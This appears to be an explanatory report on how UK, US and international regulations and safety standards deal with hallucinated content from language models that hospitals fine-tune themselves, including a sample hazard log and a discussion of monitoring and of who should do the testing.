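The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI devices in Great Britain as a kind of medical software under regulations from 2002. It also runs a programme to explore difficult regulatory questions with developers. A report from that programme, the *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, counts factual inaccuracies, fabricated content and nonsensical output as hallucinations. The report informs later policy but creates no duties. Since June 2025, separate rules have required manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan for each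 device on the British market and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

These device rules largely leave out software that a hospital makes and uses only for its own patients. In England, two NHS standards fill much of the gap. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes a health IT system, including a hospital that builds its own, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a suitably trained clinician and approves the work. The standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, but the 2018 versions predate today's language models and don't mention invented content.

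In its April 2025 guidance on AI note-taking, NHS England asks organisations to meet both standards and treats hallucinated output as a risk to control. It also advises that a product using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. A scribe that only transcribes speech may not be.

### Voluntary guidance

Some voluntary guidance addresses hallucination more explicitly. The generative AI profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024 lists "confabulation" among the technology's main risks. One example it gives is a false summary of patient information that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The profile advises organisations to record how they adapted a pretrained model, including by fine-tuning. It also notes that access to the original model helps to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining,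 which is the reason to ask both versions the same questions about unseen people.

The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models warns about false and incomplete statements. It makes recommendations to governments, developers and the organisations that deploy models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model could be both a developer and a deployer. The guidance recommends that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale.

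In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. The guidance has seven elements, including local risk assessment, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. None is specifically about invented content, and hospitals did not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

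| Framework | Covers a hospital's own fine-tuned model? | Names invented content? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance | Depends on purpose; enforcement unclear | Not in its four conditions | Intended use, data sources, validation results |
| EU device law and AI Act | Partly, with an in-house exemption | No | Design and risk documents; logs for high-risk systems |
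| MHRA device rules | Mostly not, if used only in-house | In the Airlock report, not the law | Technical file, surveillance plan |
| NHS safety standards | Yes, in England | No, but the note-taking guidance does | Hazard log, safety case |
| NIST profile | Yes, voluntary | Yes, as "confabulation" | Record of changes to the model, test results |
| WHO guidance | Yes, voluntary | Yes | Audits and impact assessments |
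| Joint Commission guidance | Yes, voluntary | Not as a separate element | Local assessment, monitoring and incident records |

### A hazard log and a safety case

The paperwork starts with an intended-use statement, which specifies who will use the system, for which patients and for what purpose. For the hospital in the example, the statement might be "Answers clinicians' questions about patients registered at this hospital, using only their records." Under that statement, any diagnosis for an unregistered person is a failure, even if it is correct.

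A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm someone, along with each one's cause, controls and remaining risk. The entry below is invented. Its risk scores follow the five-point example scale in the NHS standards, which combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant states a diagnosis for someone with no record at the hospital |
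| Possible harm | A clinician treats a disease the patient doesn't have, for example with insulin |
| Cause | The model trained on files that always contained an answer, and its weights hold no list of known patients |
| Risk before controls | Major severity, high likelihood: 4 out of 5 |
| Controls | Software searches the patient register first and returns "no record found" without running the model; every answer links to a source note |
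| Test evidence | No invented answers to 3,000 questions, each about a different person with no record (95% upper bound: 0.1%) |
| Remaining risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5. A user could choose the wrong person with the same name, or an update could bypass the search |
| Owner and review | Clinical safety officer; repeat the test after any change to the model, instructions or search |

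The weakest step in this entry is inferring the likelihood score from the test result. The test measures how often the system invents an answer, whereas the score is for how often a patient comes to harm. At the workload assumed earlier, a rate of 0.1% would mean about seven invented answers a year, and the score also depends on how many of those a clinician would act on.

Clinician sign-off is the usual control at that point. Basu and Huynh report that human review reduced hallucinations by 85–95% in the studies they examined, which would leave at most about one invented answer a year. That estimate is probably optimistic for a busy ward, because reviewers often miss plausible errors. A hospital should treat sign-off as a second safeguard, not as a reason to accept a poor test result.

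A safety case is the argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and the evidence for it. For this hazard, the argument might be that the model never runs without a matched record, that the test confirmed this, and that someone would notice if it stopped being true. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge its assumptions, for example by asking whether staff can open the model in a separate window that has no register search. If they can, the hospital also needs to test the model without its main control.

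### After the system goes live

Local validation means testing a system on the hospital's own patients, software and ways of working before relying on it. A supplier's results can't fully replace this, because the hospital's register search helps prevent the system from making things up. The supplier also can't know which names are missing from the register.

Incident reporting collects only the errors that people notice. Staff report them within the hospital, which may pass them to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer reports serious ones to the regulator. When a hospital has built the model itself, errors may not be reported outside the hospital. If everyone believes an invented diagnosis, nobody reports it, so few reports may reflect a lack of checking rather than few errors.

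Monitoring has to look for errors that nobody has reported. In the example system, software could count the searches that found no patient and raise an alarm if the system answered anyway. Staff could also compare a random sample of signed notes with their sources each month. A supplier can change the underlying model without the hospital changing its own software, and Katten's summary suggests that monitoring may need to cover that model too.

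The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could work for errors that quickly become obvious, but it is a poor way to handle invented patient details, which can stay in a record for years and are easy to test for before release.

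### Who should do the testing?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part approach to risk, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would bear much of the cost, but its concern is reasonable for small developers because each extra round of clinical testing costs the same however few hospitals buy the product.

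Hospitals mostly want manufacturers to monitor AI devices. The American Hospital Association made their case in an earlier FDA consultation, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the association cited hallucinations as one reason to evaluate devices after deployment, and that many hospitals lack the resources to do it. The association also asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and fit new requirements into existing rules, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

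Survey evidence supports the hospitals' point about resources. In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that had more money or developed their own models were more likely to run these checks. The survey covered prediction tools and relied on hospitals' own reports, so it can't show how many hospitals check text-generating models for made-up content. That share is probably lower, because checking a prediction against an outcome is easier than checking a paragraph against a patient's file.

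Making manufacturers responsible would help a small hospital that buys a finished product, but not one that fine-tunes its own model, because that hospital is effectively the manufacturer. If it can't afford to test the model on a few hundred people who weren't in its training data, it probably can't afford to maintain the model safely either. A regional body could run these tests for several small hospitals if each supplied its own register and settings.

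There is little evidence that any of these procedures reduces hallucination. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) found 21 relevant sources, of which 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. The other five were empirical studies that tested models and technical methods, and none compared hospitals with and without a hazard log, a safety case or an outside audit. The argument for these practices rests on experience with other safety-critical systems and on the fact that hospitals have to look for hazards before they can fix them.

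Banks have worked under stricter expectations for longer. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance (SR 11-7) telling banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them in use and have people independent of the developers validate them. The Bank of England's regulatory arm has applied similar principles to larger banks since May 2024. These rules cover models that a bank builds as well as those it buys, so they avoid the gap in oversight of models that hospitals build in-house. Following them takes a staff of validators that few hospitals could match. A bank can also often measure a bad model's cost in its accounts, while a hospital may never learn that a model invented a patient's diagnosis.
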